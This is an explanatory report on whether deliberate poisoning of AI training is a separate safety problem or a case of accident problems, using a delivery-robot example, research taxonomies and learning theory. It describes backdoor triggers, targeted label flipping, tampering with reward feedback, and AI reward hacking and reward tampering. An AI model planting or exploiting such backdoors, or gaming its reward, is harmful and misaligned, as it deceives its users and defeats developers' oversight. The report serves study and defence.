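# Is the deliberate poisoning of an AI system's training a separate safety problem?

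## What the question asks

In machine learning, poisoning means deliberately altering the material a system learns from in order to change what it learns. Suppose a delivery robot learns its way around an office building by trial and error. Staff press a button to approve each good delivery, and after some weeks the robot settles on its routes. A tenant on the second floor wants it to pass his door, perhaps so that he can read the labels on other people's parcels. He can arrange this without touching the robot. On training days he could park a trolley in the short corridor, so that the robot learns the longer route past his office. Or he could get hold of the approval button and press it whenever the robot goes by. Either way, the trained robot passes his door, and an engineer who read through its code would find nothing wrong.

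Robots can also learn bad routes without deliberate interference. A cleaner may leave a trolley in the same corridor, or a careless member of staff may approve the wrong deliveries. AI safety researchers call such harm an accident, and they have spent a decade studying how it happens. The question is whether the tenant's interference needs its own research, defences and rules, or whether it is another instance of three problems first described as accidents: side effects, reward hacking and distributional shift. If poisoning is only a special case, a developer who solves the accident problem may also gain protection against the tenant. Otherwise, the developer could fix every accident on the list and still ship a robot that passes the door.

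A learning system acquires its behaviour from training data rather than from rules written by hand. Training data are the examples that developers supply, such as labelled pictures for an image classifier or huge quantities of text for a language model. A robot that learns by trial (reinforcement learning) gathers its own data by moving about, so the training environment, here the building, limits what it can learn from. Reward is the number that such a learner receives after acting, and training pushes it towards whatever brings in the most reward over time. *Reinforcement Learning* (Poole and Mackworth, 2023) gives the example of a robot that is rewarded for completing tasks and punished for dangerous behaviour. The learner starts without a model of how the world responds to its actions or how the reward works, and has to find out both by acting. Feedback is a looser term for people's judgements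 of what a system did, such as presses of the approval button, and developers often turn it into reward. The tenant therefore changes the data when his trolley alters the environment, and changes the reward when he presses the button.

### Accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists five accident problems, with a cleaning robot as the running example. An accident is harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that arises from the design or training of the system. The designer wants some task done, and may have specified it only loosely, and the resulting system does something harmful that the designer did not expect. Poole and Mackworth discuss the same five problems in *Social Impact*, a section of their textbook, mostly using a delivery robot.

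Two of the five problems matter less for the comparison with poisoning. Scalable oversight is the problem of a designer who can tell good behaviour from bad but can't check often enough. A delivery robot, for example, has to generalise from the few occasions when somebody checked its work. Safe exploration concerns harm done while learning. The best way to deliver coffee may be safe, but a robot that is still trying things out may throw the coffee at someone before it receives any penalty. Both problems overlap slightly with poisoning (when approvals are scarce, for instance, each false one is likely to have more influence), but the case for treating poisoning as an old problem rests on the other three.

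A side effect is harm to something that the stated objective leaves out. A delivery robot rewarded only for speed may spill coffee on the carpet or run over a cat, because its objective covers neither. Poole and Mackworth add that outdoors it may have to run over ants, so the aim cannot be to have no effects. A designer also cannot list every possible breakage in advance, so Amodei and colleagues looked for a general penalty on changing the environment. The naive version measures how far the world is from its starting state, but they saw that a robot under that penalty would resist every change, including changes that other people make. A better version compares the present state of the world with the state it would be in if the robot had stood still, so that the penalty applies only to the robot's own contribution.

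Reward hacking means that the learner scores highly on the stated reward in a way its designer did not intend. A robot whose goal is to have no undelivered mail can put the mail in the garbage. One whose goal is to have no unfulfilled tasks can hide so that nobody gives it any. Each robot has found an easy way to satisfy the letter of its objective, without malfunctioning. Amodei and colleagues trace this to several causes. The robot's sensors may show only part of what matters, so an office can appear clean when the robot closes its eyes. A measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions may stop tracking it once a learner optimises hard for the measure, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. The reward also has to come from something physical, a sensor or a person, that a capable agent could interfere with. That last cause brings the accident very close to the attack, since the difference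 is whether the robot or the tenant tampers with the button.

Distributional shift is a difference between the data used to train a system and the data it meets in use. Amodei and colleagues write *p*₀ for the training distribution and *p*\* for the one in use. They want a system that moves from *p*₀ to *p*\* to often perform well and to recognise when it is performing badly. Recognising poor performance matters because learning systems can be wrong with great confidence. A cleaning robot trained on factory floors may use harsh chemicals in an office, or wash a pet with soap the first time it meets one.

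One family of repairs assumes covariate shift, meaning that the inputs *x* change but the right answer *y* for a given input does not (*p*₀(*y*|*x*) = *p*\*(*y*|*x*)). The developer can then weight each training example by *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), so that situations common in use but rare in training count for more. The estimates become very unstable unless *p*₀ and *p*\* are close. Amodei and colleagues also warn that nobody can test the assumption, which is worse for safety because the system may fail without any sign.

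Poisoning is not strictly an accident, because somebody intended the result, but that doesn't settle much about whether it is a separate problem. The definitions of the three problems mention the designer's objective, the designer's intention and the two sets of data, and none of them requires the cause to be accidental. Amodei and colleagues put security on a separate list of related problems, but they also count a learned reward function's weakness to adversarial inputs as a form of reward hacking. So one can argue that the tenant has only caused on purpose something that also happens by chance.

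### Poisoning and its forms

Researchers use the word "poisoning" in different ways. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, apply it to any attack on the training stage, whether the attacker controls some of the data, the labels, the model's parameters or the code of the learning algorithm. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that some researchers use it only when an attacker supplies altered data to a victim, who then trains the model with an honest procedure. Others include attackers who train a corrupted model themselves and hand it over. The narrower sense is more useful for a comparison with accidents, because it covers cases where the developer's own training does the damage. This report extends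 that sense to systems that learn from an environment or from feedback. Poisoning here means the deliberate alteration of training data, training environment or feedback, and excludes direct edits to a finished model.

The crudest aim of poisoning is to make a system worse at everything. Security researchers call this an availability attack, because the victim loses the use of the system. Spam filters were an early target. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes work in which tampered training messages led a filter to treat legitimate mail as spam. The tenant would achieve something similar by pressing the approval button at random until the robot could no longer find any office. Vassilev and colleagues note that a developer who monitors ordinary performance measures can usually detect damage on that scale.

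Targeted poisoning changes a few chosen outputs and leaves the rest alone. Goldblum and colleagues cite an attack on speech recognition that changed how the system classified a particular person saying a particular digit. A test that averages over thousands of speakers would hardly show the change. They also cover attacks on systems that learn from reward, where the attacker changes the reward after a choice so that the system comes to prefer a worse option. The tenant does roughly the same thing with the button.

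A backdoor is behaviour planted in training that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. The delivery robot might keep to the short corridor every day except when a red umbrella stands in the lobby. Vassilev and colleagues date the technique to 2017, when researchers put a small patch on some of an image classifier's training pictures and changed the labels. The classifier then put any picture with the patch into the category the attacker had picked. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the attacker needs the planted behaviour to appear reliably with the trigger and the model to keep its usual behaviour and abilities without it. Ordinary evaluation can therefore miss a backdoor, because testers don't know to include the trigger. Since the behaviour stays hidden without the trigger, the attacker usually needs access to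 both the training data and the inputs of the system in use.

Recent surveys still mainly distinguish attacks that cause general damage from attacks that plant particular behaviour. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) separates availability attacks from integrity attacks, which include backdoors and other targeted changes. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes attacks ranging from false labels that lower overall performance to triggers that leave accuracy on clean inputs intact.

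These categories were developed for classifiers, which pick one label from a list, and they fit text less well. An attacker may want a language model to include an insult in its answers, and Fendley and colleagues point out that the old choice between one specific wrong label and any wrong label does not cover this case. They also describe attacks with no added trigger, where the planted behaviour appears on ordinary inputs of a chosen kind, such as anything about political issues. The attacker then does not need to interact with the system after its developer deploys it. Whether to call this a backdoor or a targeted attack is partly a matter of preference, but under the definition above it is a backdoor only if the attacker chose the topic as a signal.

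Attacks on the inputs of a finished system are different from poisoning. Suppose the tenant waits until the robot has stopped learning and then swaps the number plates on two doors. The robot goes to the wrong door, but it has learned nothing new, so it delivers correctly again once somebody puts the plates back. Security researchers call this evasion. A similar attack on language models is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document that the finished model will read. The distinction is harder to draw for systems that keep learning in use, because an input such as a swapped plate may later become training data.

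### Four meanings of "special case"

The claim that poisoning is a special case of distributional shift, or of reward hacking, could mean any of four things, so two people can disagree about it while each is right under a different meaning. Four tests help distinguish these meanings. The tests' names are working labels, not terms from the literature.

An attack passes the definition test if it can be described as an instance of the older problem. The trolley robot trained in a building with a blocked corridor and works in one with an open corridor, so *p*₀ and *p*\* differ, and that is distributional shift. But the delivery objective also leaves out the privacy of the people whose parcels go past the tenant's door, so the harm is a side effect as well. Since one event can satisfy two definitions this easily, passing the test should not carry much weight.

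Under the mechanism test, the attack must change the learner by the same process as the accident does. The robot that finds the corridor blocked makes the same adjustment whether the cleaner or the tenant parked the trolley. The button case is less clear. In ordinary reward hacking, the learner finds a loophole that the designer left open, but here the tenant created the loophole. The arithmetic that updates the robot is identical in both cases, so the attack passes the test if the process is only that arithmetic, but fails if the process also includes how the false reward got there.

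The remedy test is the practical one, and it is whether a remedy that works against the accident also works against the attack. Amodei and colleagues suggest training on several different distributions, in the hope that a system that copes with all of them will cope with a new one. For the robot, this could mean training on many days and at many hours. That should work well against the cleaner, since the corridor will be free on most days and the robot will discover the short way. But the tenant can bring his trolley every time. He is an adaptive attacker, meaning one who watches the learner or its defences and adjusts to them, so more training days only mean that he has to bring it more often. The standing-still comparison devised against side effects does no better. It is meant to exclude the effects of other people's actions, so the tenant's trolley becomes part of the background.

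The responsibility test depends on whether the same people, duties and procedures deal with both cases, not on the learner. After the cleaner's trolley, an engineer retrains the robot and perhaps speaks to the cleaning company. After the tenant's trolley, the engineer still has to retrain the robot, but somebody also has to find out who has access to the corridor, keep the evidence, decide which of the robot's other routes to distrust, and possibly call the police. The two responses therefore only partly overlap.

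An attack can pass one of these tests and fail another. The blocked corridor passes the definition test but fails the remedy test if the tenant is persistent. Whether the approval button counts as reward hacking depends on what one takes the stated reward to be. If it is the presses of the button, the definition fits, because the robot scores highly by passing the door, which the designer never intended. If it is the rule that staff should approve good deliveries, the definition does not fit, because the tenant has broken that rule and the robot has not scored highly on it. Even then, one of the remedies that Amodei and colleagues propose against reward hacking, combining several separate rewards, may stop the tenant. Suppose the robot earns its reward only when staff press the button and the recipient also signs for the parcel. A robot that has learned only to please the button-presser then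 earns nothing, and the tenant cannot trigger the reward by himself if he controls only the button.

That proviso is important because Amodei and colleagues warn that some bad behaviour may affect all the reward signals together, and a tenant who learns about the signatures has a strong reason to make that happen. How many false presses he needs to move the route can be calculated from the size of the honest rewards, but whether he can also forge the signatures depends on the building and who has access to it.

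## How researchers have classified poisoning

Researchers who list AI failures classify poisoning in different ways. Some separate it from accidents because a person causes it on purpose. Others describe it as noisy data or distributional shift. A few do both in the same document.

### Separate lists for attacks and accidents

Amodei and colleagues left attacks out of their five problems as a matter of scope. In their introduction they express strong support for work on privacy, security and fairness, then turn to accidents as another class of problem. Near the end they list six "related problems" (privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy), each with one question and a few references. Under security, they ask what a malicious adversary can do to a machine learning system. They cite a 2015 paper by Shike Mei and Xiaojin Zhu on optimal attacks on a learner's training set,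 so they knew about poisoning and classed it as a security problem.

A footnote separates security from abuse. Security covers attacks on a legitimate system, such as a criminal's attempt to fool a face recognition system. Abuse covers attacks that an adversary makes with a system he controls, such as a criminal who trains a hacking program to break into a website. A successful poisoning attack can start as a security problem and end up close to abuse. The tenant with his trolley is at first interfering with a legitimate system, the delivery robot. Once the robot has learned to pass his door, he has some control over it and is using it against the people whose parcels it carries.

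Nothing in the paper suggests that Amodei and colleagues thought poisoning works differently from an accident. They sort their five problems by where in the process things went wrong. With side effects and reward hacking, the designer has written down the wrong objective. With safe exploration and distributional shift, the objective is right but the system decides badly, for instance because of "insufficient or poorly curated training data". A poisoned data set is poorly curated, so it would fit easily in the second group. Amodei and colleagues also write that the related problems overlap with accidents. Their list is therefore weak evidence that poisoning is a separate problem, since it mostly reflects what they chose to write about.

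*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), by Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard, classifies failures as intentional or unintentional. It defines an intentional failure as one caused by an active adversary trying to subvert the system for her own ends. An unintentional failure happens when a system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The paper lists eleven intentional failures, with poisoning second, and six unintentional ones, beginning with reward hacking, side effects and distributional shift.

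Their examples make the division look natural because only one of the failures was intended. For distributional shift, they use an experiment from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), in which two learning agents avoided lava in a simulation but failed to avoid it after the experimenters moved it slightly. For poisoning, they cite researchers who poisoned a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Malicious samples at a poisoning rate of 8% changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients.

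The entries for attacks also hold more detail than those for accidents. For each attack, Siva Kumar and colleagues record whether it compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three properties that computer security traditionally protects. They also record how much the attacker has to know and whether he exceeds his authorised access. For accidents, they always list what is compromised as "safety of the system", and there is no column on access. The rows for poisoning and distributional shift each give a description and an example, but Siva Kumar and colleagues do not compare the two, so their scheme leaves open whether the failures resemble each other.

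Siva Kumar and colleagues classify attacks partly by whether they violate authorised access in the traditional sense. They judge that poisoning does not, because the attacker needs no special privileges and sends data just as an ordinary user would. They list backdoors separately and count them as a violation, with the example in mind of a malicious company that trains a model for a customer and abuses the customer's trust. A backdoor that an outsider plants through public training data would fit better under poisoning. So even among security researchers, how an attack is classified can depend on who trained the model.

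#### What Microsoft did with the scheme

Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted a common vocabulary for software developers, security incident responders, lawyers and policymakers. Researchers had published more than 200 papers on attacks against machine learning in the previous two years, and practitioners could not keep up. The authors worked with security and machine learning teams across Microsoft, 23 external partners, a standards organisation and several governments to see how people would use a first draft. Developers and lawyers often interpreted a machine learning failure as a familiar software attack, such as data theft, so the authors revised the document to stress how the two differ.

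They also report that Microsoft changed its software development process across the organisation. Engineers who build machine learning systems now have a threat model to work through before release, a structured account of who might attack a system and how. Incident responders have a standard process for classifying discovered weaknesses. A companion document, the "bug bar", rates each weakness on the same scale as ordinary software flaws, so a poisoning report can trigger a response similar to that for any other security report.

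This is the most practical evidence for a separate category, and it bears mainly on the responsibility test. A large company found it useful to give attacks on learning systems to people who already handle attacks. But the usability study doesn't show that accidents and attacks need separate lists. The confusion the paper describes was between attacks on machine learning and attacks on ordinary software, and the paper reports no trial of one combined list against two. It also declines to recommend technical defences, because the right defence depends on the situation, so its scheme is of little help with the remedy test.

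The scheme separates failures by whether anyone attacked the system, even though the mistakes may be much the same. When a classifier misreads an image, the failure is intentional if an attacker slightly altered the image, but unintentional if the image was unaltered and happened to be hard for the classifier, which the scheme calls a "natural adversarial example". Poisoning has no unintentional counterpart of this kind. The careless member of staff who accidentally corrupts the robot's training by approving the wrong deliveries has no obvious place among the six unintentional failures.

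### Noise and shift

That member of staff is easier to place in a security survey. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey common in security research), treat safety as outside their scope and refer readers to Amodei and colleagues. But they describe a poisoning attack as a case of learning from noisy data, and the noise need not come from an adversary. On this view, the careless approvals and the tenant's false ones are both noisy data.

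The standard theory of learning assumes that the training examples and the later inputs come from one unknown distribution. An attacker who changes the examples in effect changes the distribution behind them. In the notation of Amodei and colleagues, the attacker has changed *p*₀, the training distribution, but not *p*\*, the distribution of later inputs. Papernot and colleagues trace most attacks on machine learning to this sort of mismatch, and suggest methods for handling drifting distributions as a defence.

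The researchers described attacks this way because work on the subject was scattered across machine learning, security, statistics and the theory of computation. A shared description lets people in one field use results from another. The description is also accurate, but incomplete. A tired annotator and an attacker could give a developer the same file of wrong labels, and training on it would produce the same model in either case.

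In practice, an attacker and a careless annotator are unlikely to produce the same mislabeled data. Papernot and colleagues describe experiments in which Biggio and colleagues attacked support vector machines, which are classifiers that draw a boundary between two classes. When Biggio and colleagues flipped labels at random, they had to flip about 40% of them to degrade the classifier's performance. When they prioritized examples that the model classified with confidence, flipping 30% caused a comparable drop. An attacker who flips labels at random is hard to distinguish from a careless annotator, but one who chooses which labels to flip can do comparable damage with fewer flips. Papernot and colleagues note that finding damaging examples takes a lot of computation and some knowledge of the learner. They also doubt whether the result for random flips would hold with more than two classes.

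The difference between 40% and 30% is not dramatic, and a defence that copes with a lot of random noise would presumably give some protection against chosen noise too. But the word "noise" omits the attacker's search for which changes to make. Papernot and colleagues account for this in the rest of their survey, which they organise around a threat model covering what the attacker wants, what he knows and which parts of the system he can reach. He may insert examples, edit existing ones or, if the system learns by trial, change the environment it learns in, as the tenant does with his trolley. They note that an attacker without limits could make the learner learn anything, so every analysis has to assume some bound on what he can do. Poisoning can still be called a distributional shift, but that description leaves out most of what a defender would want to know.

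### Triggers as misleading features

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, state the special-case claim most precisely, though only for backdoors. They object that earlier writers linked distribution shift and safety by loose analogy, and try instead to match the definitions term by term.

Liu and colleagues start from spurious correlation, a statistical link between two things when neither causes the other. Suppose a developer trains a classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and nearly all the waterbirds in the training pictures have water behind them. The classifier may learn to rely on the background and so misclassify a waterbird standing in a wood as a landbird. They call this kind of shift environmental change. Some features of the input, such as the bird's shape, keep the same relation to the right answer everywhere, while others, such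 as the background, do not.

A backdoor trigger plays the same role as the water. Every picture with the trigger in the poisoned training data has the label the attacker wants, but elsewhere the trigger is unrelated to what a picture shows. The comparison holds whether the attack puts false labels on pictures or leaves every label correct. For the delivery robot, the red umbrella in the lobby is a background feature that somebody has tied to a particular route.

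The same category includes accidents. Liu and colleagues give the example of a driving agent whose training environment has traffic jams only in the daytime. Although nobody planted the link, the agent may learn to associate jams with bright light, and then fail to predict or respond to a jam at night. If the classification is right, the night-time failure and the umbrella are two cases of one problem, and in both the developer must stop the learner from relying on a feature that will not be reliable outside training.

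Liu and colleagues conclude that methods for dealing with backdoors and accidental shortcuts should transfer in both directions. Backdoor defenders could use invariant learning, which trains a model to use only features whose relation to the answer stays the same across several environments. Researchers who study accidental shortcuts could borrow from backdoor detection, which looks for telltale patterns in a model's neuron activations or training losses. This is mostly a proposal for now. Liu and colleagues write that the two fields remain largely separate, and they cite only three works that treat backdoors as spurious correlations. One of them, *Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense*, first trains a biased model to pick up the misleading feature and then trains a clean model on features independent of it.

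The definitions also differ in a way that may matter for remedies. In Liu and colleagues' definition of a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses the trigger, how to insert it and how much of the data to poison. The attacker aims to make the model as accurate as possible on clean inputs and as likely as possible to produce the output he wants on triggered ones. Their definition of environmental change includes no such choices. Water appears in pictures of waterbirds because the birds live near it, and it would stay there whatever the developer did.

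Invariant learning compares environments, so it can discount the water if some of the training pictures come from places where the birds and backgrounds mix differently. An attacker who knows that the developer will make this comparison could try to plant the trigger in every source of data, so that it looks as reliable as the bird. How hard that would be depends on how many sources there are and who controls them, which the match between the definitions does not determine. The match also covers only attacks that plant a trigger through the training data, and Liu and colleagues concede that a few of those do not fit their definition. It leaves out much other poisoning, such as attacks meant only to make the system perform badly, which need no trigger.

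### Attacks in a survey of alignment

AI alignment is research on making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a long survey of the field, discusses attackers in several places and classifies them differently each time.

Ji and colleagues treat a lack of adversarial robustness as a failure under distributional shift. A developer trains a system on ordinary inputs, and an attacker later gives it inputs designed to make it fail. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer adds hostile inputs to the training set so that it looks more like the conditions of use. This account concerns attacks on a finished system and assumes that "the training inputs are not adversarially constructed". Poisoning violates that assumption, so the account does not support treating all attacks as distributional shift.

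Part of the argument still applies, since poisoned training data also differ from the conditions of use. To a developer who doesn't know about a trigger, an input that contains it will look like any other unexpected input. The remedy applies less well. To train away the robot's response to the umbrella, an engineer would have to add runs in which an umbrella stands in the lobby and the robot correctly takes the short corridor. That might well work, but she would first have to guess that the trigger was an umbrella. She would also need to keep the tenant out of the new training runs.

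Ji and colleagues place corrupted feedback among the causes of misalignment. They point out that the people who judge a model's answers may disagree because of their different cultural backgrounds, and that some may also "introduce biases deliberately". They list both problems as limitations of human feedback. This is close to treating deliberate poisoning as a special case of unreliable feedback, since a developer who trains on human judgements has to cope with bad ones wherever they come from.

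In the same survey, Ji and colleagues describe reward tampering as a special case of reward hacking in which an AI system corrupts the process that produces its reward. The tenant also corrupts that process, but he is outside the system, so his button presses count as untruthful feedback. It would be reward tampering if the robot learned to press the button itself.

The tenant is also hard to place under malicious use. Ji and colleagues say malicious use might not count as an alignment failure, because a system that does what a malicious user wants is aligned with that user. The poisoned robot does what the tenant wants, but he is not its user. Its users get something they did not ask for, so the robot is misaligned with them by the survey's definition of alignment.

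### What a category can establish

Some of these difficulties arise without an attacker. Ji and colleagues admit that two of their accident categories can be hard to tell apart. Their example is a language model that is trained to be helpful, honest and harmless but occasionally gives a harmful answer. If that answer would have earned a low reward in training, the failure looks like goal misgeneralisation, in which a system carries a wrong aim into new conditions. If the labellers had an incentive to give high marks for helpfulness, the same answer would have earned a high reward, and the failure is reward hacking. Telling the two apart requires knowing how the labelling was done. Since categories of accident overlap even without an attacker, it is not surprising that poisoning overlaps with accidents, and this overlap is a weak argument for merging them.

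A classification reflects what its authors found useful. Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted incident responders to know which procedure to follow, so they sorted cases by whether anyone had attacked. Papernot and colleagues wanted to combine results from several fields, so they looked for a description those fields could share. Both choices are reasonable, but neither depends on whether poisoning and accidents have the same cause inside the learner or can be fixed the same way.

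Liu and colleagues' scheme comes closest to yielding a testable prediction. If a trigger is just another misleading background, then a method that stops a classifier from relying on water in the background should also stop it from relying on a trigger. Researchers could check this by running one such method on both problems, then again against an attacker who knows which method they are using.

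## Theory of learning from a fixed data set

Learning theorists have done part of that comparison with proofs. They study the simple case in which a learner receives a fixed set of examples, trains on it and then goes into use. Attackers who react while a learner is still training have more options, and analyzing them requires a different theory. A proof can cover every learner and every attack of a stated kind, which no set of experiments can do, but it depends on what the theorist assumes about the attacker.

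Suppose the engineer trains the delivery robot from last year's log instead of by trial and error. Each entry describes a delivery, including its route and whether the lift was working, and records whether staff approved. The learner has to find a rule that predicts approval, which the robot then uses to choose its routes. Putting a trolley in the corridor no longer helps the tenant, but he may be able to add entries to the log.

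### Poisoned data as a shifted distribution

Let *D* be the distribution that honest entries come from. If the tenant supplies a share η of the log and draws his entries from some distribution *Q* of his own choosing, the learner trains on examples from

*P* = (1 − η)*D* + η*Q*.

*P* is the training distribution and *D* is the distribution in use, which Amodei and colleagues write as *p*₀ and *p*\*. Theorists often measure the gap between two distributions by their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any one event. For an event *A*, the difference here is *P*(*A*) − *D*(*A*) = η(*Q*(*A*) − *D*(*A*)). Since *Q*(*A*) − *D*(*A*) lies between −1 and 1, the distance between *P* and *D* is at most η.

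"The rule gives the wrong answer" is one such event. The error of a rule *h* on honest data therefore cannot exceed its error on the poisoned data by more than η:

error on *D* ≤ error on *P* + η.

If the tenant wrote 1% of the log, and a rule is wrong about 2% of entries drawn from the same mixture, the rule is wrong about at most 3% of honest deliveries. This bound holds for any *Q*, including one that a careless member of staff produced. Poisoning a fixed data set therefore passes the definition test for distributional shift. Papernot and colleagues also described such poisoning as distributional shift, but in words, and the formula adds a limit on the size of the shift.

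Covariate-shift weighting fails here, however, because a false label breaks its assumption that the right answer for a given input stays the same. Reweighting the inputs cannot correct their labels. Liu and colleagues generalize the method to weight each input and label together. That would work in principle, but the engineer would have to know how often honest staff approve each kind of delivery, which is what she is training the learner to find out. Accidental label errors cause the same difficulty.

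### Random label errors

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) studies learning from a teacher who makes random mistakes. Its example is a customs official who has to learn to recognise smugglers by sight. During training, staff search every traveller, so the official sees what each person looks like and learns whether they are a smuggler. The customs service might accept a rule that misjudges 20% of travellers (a tolerance ε of 0.2) and want to be 98% sure that training produces a rule at least that good. The remaining 2%, written δ, allows for the chance that the travellers seen in training are unrepresentative.

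Suppose the official is choosing among *N* possible rules, one of which is correct. If every label is correct, the official can look at *m* = (1/ε)ln(*N*/δ) travellers and keep any rule that fits them all. A rule with an error above ε fits one random traveller with probability below 1 − ε, and fits all *m* with probability below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*) = δ/*N*. The chance that at least one such rule fits them all is therefore below δ. For 1,000 rules, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.02, 217 travellers are enough. But a single wrong label can make the method fail, because the correct rule may then no longer fit every traveller, and there may be no other rule that does.

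Angluin and Laird's solution is to choose the rule with the fewest disagreements. They assume that each label is wrong with probability η, independently of everything else. The correct rule then disagrees with a share η of the examples. A rule with true error *d* disagrees when it is wrong and the label is right, or when it is right and the label is wrong, which adds up to

*d*(1 − η) + (1 − *d*)η = η + *d*(1 − 2η).

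As long as η is below one half, every bad rule disagrees with the labels more often than the correct rule does, by at least ε(1 − 2η). The number of examples needed to detect that gap grows with one over its square, so for this method noise multiplies the sample size by 1/(1 − 2η)². The factor is about 1.6 when 10% of labels are wrong, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. At 50%, the labels are random, so no amount of data is enough.

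Angluin and Laird also show that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take an impractical amount of computing, although they give a fast method for one important class of rules. When about 40% of the labels are flipped at random, a learner is guaranteed to succeed under the theory only if it can get 25 times as much data, which is difficult when the training set is fixed. This may help to explain why random flips at that rate degraded the support vector machines that Biggio and colleagues attacked.

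### Errors in the worst place

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, dropped the assumption that errors are random. In their model, each example is genuine with probability 1 − η. Otherwise it can be anything, including one chosen by an adversary who has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution of examples and the learner's internal state. Kearns and Li proved that, except for some trivial classes of rules, no learner can guarantee an error below ε once η reaches ε/(1 + ε).

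A simplified version of their proof needs only one rare input. Suppose that on 5% of honest deliveries, the robot passes the tenant's door while the lift is out of order. The engineer is choosing between two rules that differ only in whether staff approve or disapprove of these deliveries.

If staff in fact disapprove of this kind of delivery, an honest log of 10,000 entries has about 500 disapprovals of it, and the tenant adds 500 approvals. If staff in fact approve, the honest log has about 500 approvals, and somebody who dislikes the tenant adds 500 disapprovals. The two resulting logs are the same, so a learner cannot tell from either one which rule is correct. It has to guess, and a wrong guess means an error of 5%.

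In general, if the rare input has probability ε, its true label turns up with probability (1 − η)ε and the false one with probability η. The two are equally common when

η = (1 − η)ε, which gives η = ε/(1 + ε).

For ε = 0.05, this is 4.8%, or 500 entries out of 10,500. An attacker who controls a larger share can fill the surplus entries with honest data.

*Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* confirms that the limit holds however much data the learner has, and adds that learning takes many examples when the noise rate is just below it. When the noise rate falls short of the limit by Δ, a learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + *d*/Δ examples, where *d* now measures how rich the class of possible rules is. Random flips at a rate of 4.8% would do much less harm, since Angluin and Laird's factor is only 1.22 at that rate. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*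 (2025) draws the same contrast. Many efficient algorithms can reach any desired accuracy when flips are random and occur at any fixed rate below one half, but adversarial noise keeps the learner's error from falling much below the noise rate.

The limit isn't overly pessimistic either. Suppose the learner has unlimited data from *P* and picks the rule that disagrees with the smallest share of it. The correct rule disagrees only with planted examples, so it disagrees with at most a share η of the data, and the chosen rule disagrees with no more than that. Honest examples make up 1 − η of the data, so the chosen rule's error on them is at most η/(1 − η), or about 5% at a noise rate of 4.8%. For finite samples, Kearns and Li prove a guarantee for rules that nearly minimise disagreements, but only for noise rates below ε/4.

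A learner can do a little better by randomising its predictions. If it guesses between the two possible answers with equal probability whenever the rare input appears, it is wrong on that input half the time whichever rule is correct, so the attacker does only half the damage. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* gives a randomised strategy that, for one class of problems, tolerates noise rates up to nearly 2ε/(1 + 2ε). For ε = 0.05 that is about 9%, still far below one half.

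### Accidents in the worst place

The damage depends on where the false labels fall, so the gap between 50% and 4.8% does not prove that malice is a different problem from carelessness. All 500 of the tenant's false entries were for deliveries past his door with the lift out of order. If careless staff had instead mislabelled 500 entries at random in an honest log of 10,500, about 25 of the errors would have fallen among the 525 deliveries of that kind, leaving 500 correct labels and 25 wrong ones there.

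An accident can produce the same false examples. Suppose the approval terminal shares a circuit with the lift, and while the lift is down the terminal logs an extra approval each time the robot passes the tenant's door. The log is identical to the one the tenant produced, so the learner learns the same thing from it. Kearns and Li's theorem applies to both logs because it is about the false examples themselves, regardless of who, if anyone, chose them.

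Kearns and Li had such cases in mind, including an occasionally faulty teacher, unreliable communication equipment and hardware that malfunctions in bursts. They studied the worst case because they saw little reason to expect real errors to fit simple assumptions.

Another of their results shows that purely random errors can sometimes be as harmful as deliberate ones. Suppose the customs official trains only on the files of people recorded as smugglers, and that 4.8% of those files belong to innocent travellers whom staff recorded by mistake. In one country, 5% of smugglers carry violin cases, the rest carry suitcases, and every innocent traveller carries a golf bag. In another country, the violin cases and golf bags are swapped. The files look the same in both countries, with many suitcases and equal small numbers of violin cases and golf bags, so the official cannot tell whether to stop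 people with violin cases or people with golf bags. Even though the errors are random, the limit is again ε/(1 + ε), because the innocent travellers all look alike. An official who also saw the files of people recorded as innocent could learn the rule at any error rate below one half.

The two noise models therefore distinguish the worst case from the average case, and an accident can also produce the worst case. Intent still matters to a developer because it affects how likely the worst case is. Most wiring faults would miss the one kind of delivery where false approvals do the most damage, but the tenant looks for that kind. A developer who worries only about accidents can estimate how errors are usually distributed and accept a small chance of disaster, but one who faces the tenant has to plan for the most damaging errors he can cause.

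The engineer also needs a value for η. Angluin and Laird show that a learner can estimate the rate of random errors from the noisy examples themselves, if the rate is below one half. But the tenant's share of the log depends on how many entries he can get into it, and to find that out she would have to ask who has access to the computer that keeps the log.

### Attackers who have read the data

An attacker can read the data before deciding what to change. This looks like an advantage over any accident, since a faulty terminal can't pick out the entries that matter most. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, asked how much this advantage helps the attacker.

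Blanc and Valiant compare two adversaries. The oblivious adversary chooses a distribution *D*′ within total variation distance η of *D* before the sample is drawn, and the learner trains on examples from *D*′. This is a distributional shift chosen for its effect. The adaptive adversary reads all *n* honest examples and then changes up to a share η of them in any way. "Adaptive" has a narrower sense here than in "adaptive attacker", because this adversary acts only once, on finished data. Kearns and Li's malicious errors lie between the two, and Blanc and Valiant extend their result to that model.

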